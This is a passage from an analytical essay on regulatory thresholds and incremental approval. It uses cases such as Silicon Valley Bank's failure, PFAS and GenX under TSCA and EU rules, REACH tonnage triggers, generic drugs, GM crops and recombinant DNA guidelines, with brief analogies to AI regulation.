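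In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply some of the stricter standards starting at $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed set tiers starting at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Supporters argued that a regional bank that took deposits and made loans was nothing like the Wall Street firms behind the crisis. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had told the Senate in 2015 that mid-sized banks like his did not threaten the financial system.

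SVB passed $50 billion in assets in 2017, so the old rules would have placed it under the stricter standards before its fastest growth began. Instead, it had $71 billion at the end of 2019 and was not subject to them. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups, which deposited the money they raised from investors during the pandemic. By the end of 2021, the bank had $211 billion. It had roughly tripled in size by growing an average of almost 15% a quarter, and no single quarter looked like a transformation.

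The Fed also measured size as an average over four quarters. For a bank that grows by 3% a year, this hardly matters, because the average reaches $100 billion when the bank has about $101 billion. At SVB's rate of growth, a bank has about $121 billion by the time its average reaches $100 billion. The delays after a bank crossed the line would also have been harmless if it grew slowly. SVB crossed it in 2021, had time to adjust to its new duties, and was not due for its first stress test under them until 2024.

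SVB had put much of the new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its market value if new bonds pay 4%. Rates rose steeply in 2022, and by the time the bank failed, its paper losses exceeded its capital. Its depositors were also unusually likely to run. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that 94% of deposits were uninsured. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed more capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about four fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed it on March 10.

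### Rules, supervisors or managers?

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's managers first. They had let the bank run a large risk from rising interest rates, and when an internal model showed that the bank was outside its risk limits, they changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022.

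Fed supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable SVB was becoming as it grew, and when they did find problems, they did not make sure the bank fixed them quickly. SVB had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. A team that dealt with smaller regional banks supervised SVB for much of its growth, and the handover to a larger team took time.

In the review's most disputed finding, Barr argued that rule changes after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. According to the review, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

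That caution seems right. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have needed enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. The Fed estimated that it would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022, so the rule would have forced it to act. But no such rule assumes that four fifths of deposits will leave in two days. An earlier stress test might also have missed the danger, because the Fed's main scenario in 2022 combined a recession with very low interest rates.

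Critics thought Barr had gone further than the evidence allowed. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* accepted the findings on managers and supervisors but blamed inflation and the Fed's own rate rises for the rest. Rising rates explain when the bank failed, but other banks faced the same rates and survived. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called the conclusions about a softer style of supervision the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. A change in culture is hard to document, and it is easy to mistake ordinary slowness for a response to new instructions.

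The argument resumed in September 2026, when Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's job, announced the first results of an outside review by the consultancy Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the review found supervisors knew or should have known about the problems by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. They hesitated because they thought doing nothing was safer for themselves than acting and being wrong. Bowman said that the 2018 law had not caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history and prepare for more deregulation.

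There are reasons to be wary of Starling's conclusion. Bowman, who commissioned the review, had voted for the Fed's 2019 rules. The Fed has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a second instalment found that supervisors had taken substantial action, but that it failed because the Fed's board and its regional banks shared authority in a confusing way. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of staff who were afraid to act.

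Barr's review claimed that the 2018 law contributed to supervisors' delay and that it allowed SVB to hold less capital and fewer liquid assets than it otherwise would have. Starling's reported findings contradict only the first claim. Even if Starling is right about the delay, the second claim may still be true.

### Raising the thresholds again

Regulators have since moved to raise the thresholds further. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed that its "heightened standards" for managing risk should begin at $700 billion in assets instead of $50 billion. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), this would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. SVB at its largest would have been far below the proposed threshold. In March 2026 the OCC also dropped its guidelines on how banks with at least $100 billion in assets should plan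 to recover from severe stress, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026).

The Fed was considering raising its own thresholds from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion and, for some requirements, from $100 billion to about $150 billion, according to a Reuters story relayed in 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). By the start of December 2026 it had not published a proposal, but Bowman had told Congress that one was coming and would update the figures every five years for inflation and economic growth. Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reported a similar effort in the Senate.

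Bowman makes a good argument for indexing in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), pointing out that a fixed dollar threshold gradually catches banks whose relative size and risk have not changed. An index also differs from the moving baseline in the continuity argument because it follows the economy, not the banks approaching the threshold. But the OCC's proposal would multiply its threshold by 14, which no measure of inflation or growth since it issued the standards in 2014 could justify. The proposal has to rest on the claim that banks between $50 billion and $700 billion don't need the standards. The figures reported for the Fed don't follow a single index either, since one threshold would rise by about 37% and the other by 50%.

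Banks also complain that crossing the $100 billion threshold can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, and that this discourages mergers between mid-sized banks. The complaint is plausible, and the problem is the same as with the 59-month mortgage in Kentucky. Raising the thresholds would only move it to larger banks.

A higher threshold would also have given SVB more time. At its rate of growth, it would have taken about nine months to go from $100 billion to $150 billion. A trigger based on growth rate or share of uninsured deposits would have applied to SVB much earlier than one based on size. Designers of size-based triggers for AI firms face the same choice between size and other measures, such as growth.

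### The four conditions in banking

The clearest failure with derivatives was that the baseline kept moving. The OCC compared each contract with the ones it had already approved, and the Fed raised its limit on securities revenue twice in a decade. Harm was also slow to show. Losses on private derivatives surfaced in the 1990s, but the mortgages behind AIG's swaps looked safe while house prices rose. When prices fell, demands for collateral weakened the firms that had to pay, which compounded the harm. Congress was able to change the law, and in 2010 it gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over most of these contracts. The government also recovered more than it had spent on AIG. But the recession that accompanied the crisis could not be undone in that way, though derivatives were only one of its causes.

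SVB differs because the baseline was a dollar amount that stayed fixed unless Congress changed it, and supervisors had about a year's warning. The warning did little good because nobody with clear authority acted on it, so visible harm protects the public only if someone is able and willing to respond. The third condition failed outright. A bank can lose deposits slowly for months and remain sound, but once enough customers expect the others to leave, each has a reason to withdraw first. Regulators undid part of the harm by protecting every depositor, including those above the usual $250,000 limit, but they could not restore the bank.

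## What happened when new chemicals were treated like the old ones?

American regulators judged new industrial chemicals largely by their similarity to older ones, even though the law since 1976 has been stricter with new chemicals, which seems inconsistent with the continuity argument. For 40 years, regulators had no good way to find out whether the older chemicals were safe.

### The 62,000 chemicals of 1976

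The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list the chemicals then in commerce. The list had about 62,000 substances, according to a primer by Denison. Companies could keep making them, and according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the law did not specifically require the EPA to review them. Exempting products already on the market from a new rule is called grandfathering.

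Congress had a practical reason for the exemption. The EPA could not have tested 62,000 chemicals at once, and factories could not have closed while it tried. Decades of use were also some evidence of safety, since people would have noticed a chemical that burned or poisoned them, but not one that slightly raised the rate of kidney cancer twenty years later.

The EPA could order tests on an older chemical, but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it were reaching people, which was hard without data. Banning a chemical was harder still. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a known cause of lung cancer. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the EPA never attempted another on that scale under the original law.

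A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a chemical that was not on the list. The EPA asked for the chemical's structure, the planned volume and uses, the expected releases and all the data the company had. But the law did not require the company to run any tests first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data.

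EPA scientists therefore predicted how a new chemical would behave from tested chemicals with a similar structure, a method known as read-across. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, wrote on its blog that this made the best of the "bum hand" the law had dealt the agency. If the EPA took no action before the review period ended, the company could start production.

Read-across was a better use of similarity than the clearance of medical devices, because similarity to an older product could count against a new one. A new dye that was similar to a known carcinogen would attract attention. But read-across works only if somebody has tested the older chemical and made the results public, and grandfathering had removed most of the pressure to do that.

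Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before production can begin, so companies can no longer go ahead just because it hasn't objected. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA Chemical Review Process* (2021), an industry summary, calls this an "affirmative safety determination". The EPA must also keep at least 20 evaluations of older chemicals under way, and it can order tests without first finding a risk. But companies still don't have to supply a minimum set of tests with a notice, so read-across remains important. Toxic-Free Future, another campaign group, welcomes the reform's enforceable deadlines in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* but expects change to stay slow.

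### What DuPont and 3M knew

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are synthetic chemicals in which fluorine atoms replace hydrogen atoms along a carbon chain. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in chemistry, and it lets these chemicals resist heat, water and grease. It also means they hardly break down, which is why people call them "forever chemicals".

The two best-known PFAS both have eight carbon atoms. DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon, and 3M used the related PFOS in products such as Scotchgard, a fabric protector. Both were in use decades before TSCA passed in 1976, so they were among the existing chemicals that the law allowed to stay on the market without a safety review.

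Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, studied 39 internal documents, mostly from DuPont, that a lawyer had obtained by suing the company. In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology reported that materials used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 two dogs died two days after a single dose of a closely related chemical.

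In 1981 DuPont learned that two of eight babies born to workers exposed to C8 had eye defects. An animal study had just found eye changes in the fetuses of rats given the chemical. DuPont moved women out of areas where they might be exposed, but told its employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) reports that a second rat study gave less worrying results and that the company allowed women back the next year. Eight births are too few to establish a cause, but the defects were a good reason to do a larger study.

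Documents that a lawyer collects for a lawsuit are not a fair sample of what a company knew or said, and 3M's medical director did publish a paper in 1980 reporting fluorine compounds in workers' blood. But the documents still show that DuPont had worrying results and did not publish them. Gaber and colleagues describe the companies' influence as "the production of silence", in contrast to the tobacco industry's funding of research to create doubt.

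TSCA kept one safeguard for grandfathered chemicals by requiring companies to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of violating this requirement. DuPont settled for a $10.25 million fine and $6.2 million for environmental projects, when it was earning about $1 billion a year from products that depended on PFOA. A fine that small, decades after the first reports, gave other companies little reason to report promptly.

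### The C8 Science Panel

The public learned about PFOA mainly because a West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued DuPont. His case established that the company had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, some of which had leached into the Ohio River and local drinking water. Neighbours then brought a class action. In the settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for a panel of three independent epidemiologists. If the panel linked a disease to PFOA, DuPont would not dispute, in claims by class members, that PFOA could cause it.

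The panel drew on health data from about 69,000 people. In 2011 and 2012 it reported a "probable link", meaning more likely than not, between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. DuPont and its spin-off Chemours later settled more than 3,500 injury claims for $670.7 million.

Later evidence has strengthened some of these findings more than others. Grandjean's comparison shows that in 2022 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine rated the evidence sufficient for kidney cancer and high cholesterol but only suggestive for thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The Academies also found sufficient evidence of two effects not on the panel's list: slower growth before birth and in infancy, and a weaker antibody response.

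As studies accumulated, the EPA lowered its advisory level for PFOA in drinking water from 400 parts per trillion in 2009 to 70 in 2016 (for PFOA and PFOS combined) and 0.004 in 2022. Anyone who had used the 2009 level as a benchmark for a substitute chemical would have been using a number that was 100,000 times too high by the EPA's 2022 estimate.

### GenX and the shorter chains

3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS. In 2006 the EPA invited eight manufacturers to phase out PFOA, and they did so by the end of 2015. The industry moved largely to PFAS with shorter chains. According to Grandjean, the amount of PFOA in a person's blood halves in about three years once exposure stops, and the amount of PFOS halves in about five. Most short-chain PFAS leave the body faster, but chain length is an unreliable guide, since PFHxS, with only six carbon atoms, takes about nine years to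 fall by half.

DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, which also has six carbon atoms. When the EPA reviewed GenX in 2009, read-across worked as intended. The agency suspected that GenX would persist and might be toxic because it resembled PFOA, so it allowed GenX only if DuPont captured 99% of the releases from production and ran more tests. In a two-year study, rats given high doses of GenX developed tumours in the liver, pancreas and testes, as rats given PFOA had.

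Researchers then found GenX in North Carolina's Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington, at an average of about 630 parts per trillion. Much of it came from a different process at the same plant, which had produced it as a by-product since about 1980. GenX had therefore been in the river for decades, even though it was introduced as a new product. The EPA's conditions did not cover the by-product because they applied only to GenX that the company made on purpose.

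Whether GenX was an improvement on PFOA, the chemical it replaced, depends on which estimate of PFOA's toxicity one uses. In 2021 the EPA estimated that a person could safely take in 3 nanograms of GenX per kilogram of body weight each day. Its 2016 figure for PFOA was 20 nanograms, which made GenX look almost seven times as toxic. In 2022 the EPA cut the PFOA figure to 0.0015 nanograms, which made GenX look 2,000 times safer. A revised estimate in 2024 reduced that to about 100 times. That comparison is still uneven, because the EPA had human studies of PFOA but had to rely on animal studies of GenX.

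GenX is probably less harmful than PFOA to someone who drinks the same amount, since it leaves the body within days or weeks. But it is just as persistent in rivers, and common carbon filters remove it less effectively than they remove PFOA. In 2019 the European Union put GenX on its list of substances of very high concern.

### Refrigerants

Refrigerants went through a similar series of substitutions, with better results. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The table gives a common example of each, using the Protocol's figures. R-410A is a mixture of two HFCs.

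| Refrigerant | Ozone damage per kilogram (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| R-410A | 0 | 2,088 |

The first replacement did less damage than the original CFC to both the ozone layer and the climate. The second, R-410A, removed the remaining ozone damage but caused slightly more warming than the first. It still caused only about a fifth as much warming as the original CFC. But demand for air conditioning was growing so fast that total warming from HFCs such as R-410A threatened to become large, and in 2016 countries agreed to phase them down too.

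The most common of the newer car refrigerants has almost no direct effect on the climate, but it breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, a very short-chain PFAS that persists in water. Each new refrigerant was better on the measure that had prompted the change, and the next problem appeared on a different measure.

### Restricting PFAS as a class

The European Union has restricted PFAS one group at a time. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* lists bans on PFOS in 2006, PFOA in 2017 and several other groups since. The most recent covered acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, which the EU added to its list of persistent pollutants in 2026, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026).

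In November 2026 the European Court of Auditors criticised this approach in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")*. It reported that restricting one PFAS takes five years on average and often leads to "regrettable substitution", in which manufacturers replace it with another PFAS already on the market. The auditors counted about 10,000 known PFAS, of which more than 1,400 are in production and use. At five years each, even a regulator that could handle 20 at a time would need 350 years to restrict 1,400.

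Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed in 2023 to restrict the whole class of PFAS instead. With a few exceptions, their definition covers any substance that contains a carbon atom bonded to two or three fluorine atoms and to no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number at around 14,000. These substances all persist in the environment or break down into others that do, so the proposal doesn't depend on showing that each is toxic.

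The proposed class-wide ban would also shift the burden of proof. Regulators previously had to show that a particular PFAS was dangerous before they could restrict it, whereas under the ban the industries that use PFAS would have to show that they need an exception. A company could no longer escape the ban by slightly altering the molecule, which is also why class-wide control of fentanyl analogues is attractive.

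Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reviewed the proposal. The risk committee concluded in March 2026 that PFAS warrant a group-wide restriction, as Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explains. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on November 19. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reports that it supports a ban with specific exceptions. The Commission plans to propose legislation in early 2027.

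Industry mainly objects that the class of PFAS is too broad. Many of the most valuable PFAS are fluoropolymers, such as the solid coating on a non-stick pan. These molecules are too large to pass easily into the body, so evidence about PFOA in blood has little bearing on them. A study for the European Parliament's industry committee, summarised by LexBlog, found few good substitutes for fluoropolymers and fluorinated gases in aircraft, semiconductors and green technology. It estimated that a restriction would cost €562.8 billion in the first year and recommended exceptions without a time limit.

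*Debunking the PFAS competitiveness report*, by the Swedish campaign group ChemSec, replies that the study looked closely at only six fluoropolymers. Fluoropolymers make up 24–40% of the PFAS on the EU market by volume, so a finding about them can't justify exempting other PFAS. Industry is right about the finished material, but factories used PFOA and GenX to produce it. An exception for the coating could therefore include strict limits on factory releases.

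The costs of inaction are also large, but they are hard to compare with the study's estimate because the figures cover different periods and different sets of chemicals. A report for the European Commission estimated that cleaning up PFAS would cost up to €1.5 trillion in one scenario and found that a complete ban by 2040 could save €110 billion, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Environmental remediation of PFAS could cost €1.5 trillion says European Commission report*.

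Regulating PFAS as a class has been slow. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* counts almost five and a half years of formal evaluation, longer than the average for a complete restriction of a single PFAS. ECHA's committees also didn't evaluate eight sectors in detail, including military equipment, machinery and printing. The European Court of Auditors noted that the EU has started no new procedures to restrict individual PFAS since the class-wide ban was proposed. If the ban fails or has many gaps, the EU will have lost several years in which it could have adopted narrower restrictions.

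### American policy since 2024

The US government still regulates PFAS mostly by naming individual chemicals. In April 2024 the EPA set its first enforceable limits for PFAS in drinking water: 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 each for GenX and two others. A year later it said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, delay the deadline for meeting them from 2029 to 2031, and withdraw the limits for GenX and the rest. If it follows through, federal law will limit the two older chemicals in tap water but not GenX, the main substitute for one of them.

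Companies that make up to 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year can apply for an exemption from full review. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substance Control Act* (2024) required the agency's approval before production under such an exemption and made PFAS ineligible, whatever the quantity. There is also pressure in the other direction, and by 2026 the EPA was inviting companies to request priority review for new chemicals connected with certain data centre projects.

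Maine and Minnesota have gone further. They define PFAS as any chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, and from 2032 they will ban most products that contain deliberately added PFAS, unless the use is currently unavoidable.

### Tonnes or hazard?

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, was adopted in 2006 and addressed the problem of grandfathering. Under earlier rules, about 100,000 substances on the market before September 1981 needed no new tests, but new ones needed testing once a company sold 10 kilograms a year. This gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals rather than develop safer ones. REACH applies "no data, no market" to both old and new chemicals.

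The more of a substance a company makes or imports each year, the more data it must supply. Each higher volume level adds tests to those required at the levels below.

| Tonnes a year | Main information required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic properties, irritation of skin and eyes, short tests on bacteria and water fleas |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study, a first screen for effects on reproduction, a safety assessment |
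| 100 | A 90-day animal study, a study of development before birth, longer tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 | Fuller studies of reproduction and, in some cases, of cancer |

Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, since a chemical produced in large amounts usually reaches more people. Like training compute, it measures quantity rather than danger. Its great advantage is that a company knows it before any testing, and inspectors can check it against sales records. Requiring more tests at higher tonnages also means that the most expensive tests apply to products with enough sales to pay for them.

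But the registration threshold misses chemicals that are dangerous in small amounts. A company that makes 900 kilograms of a substance a year doesn't have to register it. If that much PFOA all ended up in fresh water, it could bring 225 cubic kilometres of water, about two and a half times the volume of Lake Geneva, to the American limit of 4 parts per trillion. The threshold also applies to each company separately, so ten companies that each make 900 kilograms a year can put a total of nine tonnes on the market without registering. REACH also exempts all polymers from registration, including fluoropolymers. Gaps like these help explain why the auditors found that "no data, no market" had remained largely theoretical for PFAS.

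Other duties depend on how hazardous a substance is. Under EU law, a supplier must label a substance that it knows causes cancer, even if it sells only a few grams. Regulators can also list a substance as being of very high concern if it causes cancer, damages fertility, or persists and builds up in the body, and can later require companies to get permission for each use. These rules can cover a highly toxic chemical sold in tiny amounts while exempting a harmless one sold in bulk. But an untested substance has no known hazard to trigger them, so a company that suspects a problem has a reason not to investigate unless another rule requires it to.

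REACH uses both tonnage and hazard because tonnage decides who has to test, and the test results decide what further duties apply. Its first registration deadline, in 2010, covered substances made in quantities of 1,000 tonnes or more, and known carcinogens from one tonne. A chemical made in small enough quantities can escape both triggers, because it doesn't have to be tested and, without tests, may not be classed as hazardous. The American rule that denies PFAS the low-volume exemption closes part of that gap by adding a third trigger, membership of a chemical class.

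### Definition by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids the gap in another way. It has three lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check, but its ban covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, and any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose such as industry, medicine or research and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because water companies need it, yet using it to kill people is illegal. The Novichok nerve agents used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 were not listed by name until after the attack, but the Convention already banned them as weapons. Inventing a new poison therefore doesn't get around the ban. But purpose is much harder to inspect than a chemical formula, so the lists are still needed for routine checks.

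### What persistence does to small steps

With PFAS, harm was slow to appear. As at SVB, early warnings did little good, in this case because DuPont did not publish them.

PFOA was also a poor baseline. A substitute needed only to look better than a chemical manufacturers were abandoning as too dangerous, and the EPA kept changing its estimate of how dangerous PFOA was.

Each kilogram of PFAS does roughly as much damage as the last, so the harm does not compound like a chain reaction. But PFAS persist, so even equal yearly releases build up. Suppose a factory releases 100 kilograms a year into a lake. If half of what is there breaks down each year, the total never exceeds 200 kilograms. If none of it breaks down, the lake holds 2,000 kilograms after 20 years.

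A mistake is also very hard to undo. Someone who stops taking in PFOA still has about an eighth of it in their blood nine years later, and contaminated soil and groundwater can take far longer to clean. Refrigerants did better partly because ozone damage can heal. Now that most CFCs are no longer produced, scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world. Another reason is that scientists could compare every substitute with the same original gas, CFC-11.

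## When has step-by-step treatment worked?

The disasters in medicine, banking and chemicals don't show how often step-by-step treatment fails, because people remember those cases for having failed. Suppose regulators let 10,000 products through as ordinary steps and ten of them do serious harm. The failure rate is 0.1%, but a history of the well-known cases would include only the ten failures. Legislation makes this selection problem worse. Congress passed its drug law of 1938 after Elixir Sulfanilamide and Dodd-Frank after the crash of 2008, so anyone who learns about regulation from its landmark statutes mostly learns about disasters.

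Selection can also make the record look better than it is, because an undiscovered harm counts as a success. In 1990 most people would have counted PFOA among the chemicals that had caused no trouble. Recalls of 510(k) devices come closest to a proper failure rate, but even that rate ranges from under 1% to 11.4%, depending on which recalls one counts.

Cases chosen because they succeeded can't give a failure rate either, but they do provide a fair test of the four conditions, which came largely from failures. If the conditions were missing as often in the successes as in the failures, they would be of little use.

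### Generic drugs

In 1984, the Hatch-Waxman Act made it much easier for American companies to sell copies of existing drugs without repeating the original clinical trials. A generic drug must have the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original. Its manufacturer must also show that it is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and to the same extent.

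In the usual test, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the original on one occasion and the copy on another. Researchers measure the total amount of the drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration there. For each measure, they divide the copy's result by the original's and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio. The FDA normally requires the whole interval to lie between 80% and 125%.

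Those limits are stricter than they sound because the whole confidence interval must fall within them. If a copy delivers 92% as much of the drug as the original, with an interval from 79% to 107%, it fails, even though the average is only 8% off. Davit and colleagues (2009) at the FDA reviewed 2,070 of these studies and found that the copy differed from the original by an average of 3.6% in total absorption and 4.4% in peak concentration. Kesselheim and colleagues (2008) reviewed how heart drugs affected patients, rather than blood levels, and found no good evidence that the brand-name versions worked better.

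Every generic also has to match the same product. If manufacturers could compare each new generic with the last one, five successive 5% shortfalls could all pass, even though the fifth generic would be below 80% of the original. The baseline can still change, because the FDA names a new reference product when the original leaves the market, and that product may itself be a generic. But the rule prevents the long chains of predicates that led to the DePuy hip.

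The method has limits. A small difference in the dose of a drug such as warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause a clot or a haemorrhage, so the FDA applies stricter criteria to these drugs. The test also shows only what researchers measured. In 2006 the FDA approved a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL at 300 milligrams based on a study of the 150-milligram tablet. Patients complained that the generic didn't work as well. It failed when the FDA ran its own study of the larger tablet, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2012. The FDA had relied on a small-scale continuity argument when it assumed that a tablet twice the size would behave like the smaller one.

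Some companies cheated. In 2013, the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA and agreed to pay $500 million.

Apart from those lapses, all four conditions hold reasonably well for generics. The test exposes most differences before sale, the baseline barely moves, small differences don't accumulate, and a patient who does badly on a copy can usually switch back. The first condition holds least well, since the faulty antidepressant stayed on sale for almost six years.

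### Genetically modified crops

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which put genetically modified crops under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture would handle risks to other plants, the EPA would handle pesticides, and the FDA would handle food. This was the legal version of the continuity argument, and the technical version supported it. Breeders had been altering plants' genes for centuries by crossing them, and in 1989 the National Research Council found no conceptual distinction between the old methods and the new ones.

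In practice, the agencies used the old laws to give the new crops extra attention. The Department of Agriculture required permits for field trials of many modified plants, on the grounds that they might be plant pests. The FDA asked companies to consult it before selling a new modified food, and they generally did, though consultation was voluntary. So the record of these crops is not evidence of what happens when regulators do nothing special.

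In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review of about 900 publications. It found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to health than foods from conventional ones. The review compared the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified foods since the 1990s, with Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, autism and food allergies showed no pattern suggesting that the crops were a cause. The comparison could have revealed a large effect, but it could easily have missed a small one because so much else differs between the continents. The review warned that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

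Some scientists do not consider the question settled. *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck et al., 2015), a statement signed by more than 300 researchers, argued that many feeding studies had been too short and that industry had too much control over research. Krimsky and Schwab (2017) reported that six of the 20 members of the National Academies' committee had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. These are good reasons to want independent studies, but they are not evidence of harm. The best-known study that claimed to find harm reported tumours in rats fed modified maize, but it used too few rats, and they were of a strain prone to tumours. The journal retracted the study in 2013, and another journal republished it in 2014.

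Regulators couldn't safely assume that adding a single gene to a crop was a minor change. In the 1990s, the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred gave a soybean a gene from the Brazil nut to make it more nutritious as animal feed. The company abandoned the product after tests with blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts showed that it had transferred a major allergen. Researchers knew what to look for because the gene came from a familiar food. Detecting an allergen would have been much harder if the protein had been one that nobody had eaten before.

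For food safety, the conditions mostly held. Each modified crop was usually compared with a conventional crop, not with the previous modified one, and a farmer could stop planting a variety the next season. It is uncertain whether the first condition held for slow harms. The environmental record is worse. The National Academies called herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem in many places. Farmers had planted one crop after another that tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate, and heavy reliance on glyphosate favoured weeds that could survive it. No single approval caused this, and abandoning the crops would not remove the resistant weeds.

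### Recombinant DNA

By 1986 officials could also draw on a decade of laboratory experience with recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. This research had started under strict special rules. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into human gut bacteria. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss how to resume safely, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded.

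The guidelines matched the precautions to the suspected danger. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of modified organisms.

Tests then indicated that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could not easily colonise the human gut, and infectious-disease experts who met in 1977 thought it very unlikely that scientists could turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. In another experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from 1979, and within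 a few years most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in the United States in the early 1980s.

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition and lobbying by scientists and companies did as much as evidence to loosen the rules. The early evidence also came mainly from one weakened strain, so it applied less to other organisms. But over the following decades researchers did an enormous number of these experiments without the epidemic people had feared, which suggests that relaxing the rules was right, whatever the motives.

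In 1976 nobody knew whether scientists would detect a harmful microbe before it spread, and a microbe that multiplies outside a laboratory can't be recalled. The first and fourth conditions were therefore in doubt. Containment partly met them, because anything dangerous an experiment produced would probably appear inside a sealed room, where scientists could notice and destroy it. Special oversight made it safer to proceed step by step and let scientists learn which precautions they didn't need. This history is also evidence against the slippery-slope prediction that special rules only grow.

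### The cost of the 1962 drug law

Oversight can also do harm by keeping out good products. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to measure this harm. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval for drugs that the FDA did not object to in time.

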